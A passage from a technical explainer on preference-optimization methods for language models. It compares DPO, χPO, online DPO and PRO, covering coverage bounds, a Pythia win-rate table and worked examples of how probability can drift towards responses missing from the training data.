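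Adding a supervised term that rewards responses that are likely under π_ref does not help, whatever its weight. That term is equivalent to the forward KL penalty in pessimistic DPO. The two rare responses have the same reference probability, so the term has the same value whichever one the learner wrongly favors.

The lower bound is also evidence for the conjecture by Song and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot succeed if π_ref covers only the optimal policy, because in the construction, RLHF with the same fitted reward would return the same policy as DPO and fail too. The evidence is not conclusive, because Huang and colleagues measure average reward without the KL penalty and compare against a well-covered policy that need not be optimal. Their bound also allows the error to vanish slowly when β is large. They prove a similar coverage guarantee for RLHF with a chi-squared penalty,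 so the weakness they identify comes from the divergence rather than from either training method.

Their experiment used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on forum-post summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
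| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO also had a much lower KL divergence from π_ref at the same β. But the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, and the two methods were practically tied at DPO's best setting in the table. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates long training and a poorly chosen β, and weaker evidence that it produces a better model when developers tune both methods.

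χPO needs no sampling during training and no additional model. Its extra term does little, however, once a response has become much less likely than under π_ref, because z is then tiny compared with log z. When both responses in a pair lose probability, χPO therefore behaves almost exactly like DPO.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but changes the training data. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives an iterative form in which the policy from the previous round generates the responses for the next round's preference pairs. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a human expert ranks two responses from the current policy.

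Sampling new responses from the policy lets training correct a shift towards responses missing from the original data. The earlier example policy, (0.146, 0.054, 0.8), gives y3 a probability of 0.8, while the reference gives it 10^-9. If this policy generates two responses, there is a 32% chance that one is y3 and the other is y1 or y2. The policy's implicit reward for y3 is 21.7 higher than for y1, but judges prefer y1 73% of the time. The average loss on comparisons between y1 and y3 is therefore 15.9, compared with a minimum of 0.58, and the gradient strongly reduces y3's probability.

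This correction comes only after y3 has become common enough to sample. Online DPO makes lasting drift less likely but sets no limit on it. Labels that always favour the same response still push the reward gap towards infinity, and if a reward model supplies the labels, its mistakes can reinforce the drift. Online DPO also cannot handle responses outside the exact support, because any comparison that includes one makes the DPO loss undefined.

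Every round also requires new labels as well as new responses, whereas HyPO's samples need no labels.

### Restoring the term for uncompared responses

The regularising term that *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* restores comes from rewriting the DPO loss. For a single prompt, averaged over all comparisons that μ could generate, the loss has the same gradient as

−β E_{y∼μ}[ s(y) log π(y) ] + ½ E_{y,y'∼μ}[ KL( ½ ‖ σ(r_π(y) − r_π(y')) ) ].

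Here s(y) is the average win rate of y minus one half, and r_π is the implicit reward. The first term raises the probability of responses that tend to win and lowers that of responses that tend to lose. The second term pushes the policy's predicted preferences towards one half, which pulls all implicit rewards towards one another.

Only the first term needs preference labels, so the paper proposes keeping the second term in full, with an adjustable weight α. If μ covers every response and an optimum exists, all responses without data then have the same density ratio. Their total probability under the trained policy cannot exceed 1, so that ratio is at most 1/u, where u is their total probability under π_ref. This limits drift much as a reward model would if it gave every unseen response the same score.

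Suppose π_ref assigns probabilities (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) to the responses y1, y2 and y3, and the only preference label ranks y1 above y2. With β = 1, α = 2 and equal weight on all three responses in μ, the optimal policy is about (0.848, 0.145, 0.007). DPO would drive the probability of y2 towards zero and could leave y3 with any probability below 1.

The practical method, PRO, combines all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response" to avoid going through each one. The hyper response's probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so PRO needs neither extra samples nor another model. Developers have to choose α so that an optimum exists. The paper reports that PRO performs at least as well as DPO and reduces the tendency of both responses in a pair to lose probability.

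The approximation loses part of the protection. For long responses, the hyper response has a probability of nearly 1 under both π and π_ref, so its implicit reward stays close to zero and serves as a fixed point that discourages the labelled responses from moving too far up or down. But PRO does not distinguish between the responses inside the hyper response, so the policy can move probability from sensible answers to gibberish there without changing the loss. It can also move probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref, unless every other response in the group also has zero reference probability, as when y3 is the only unlabelled response in the three-response example.
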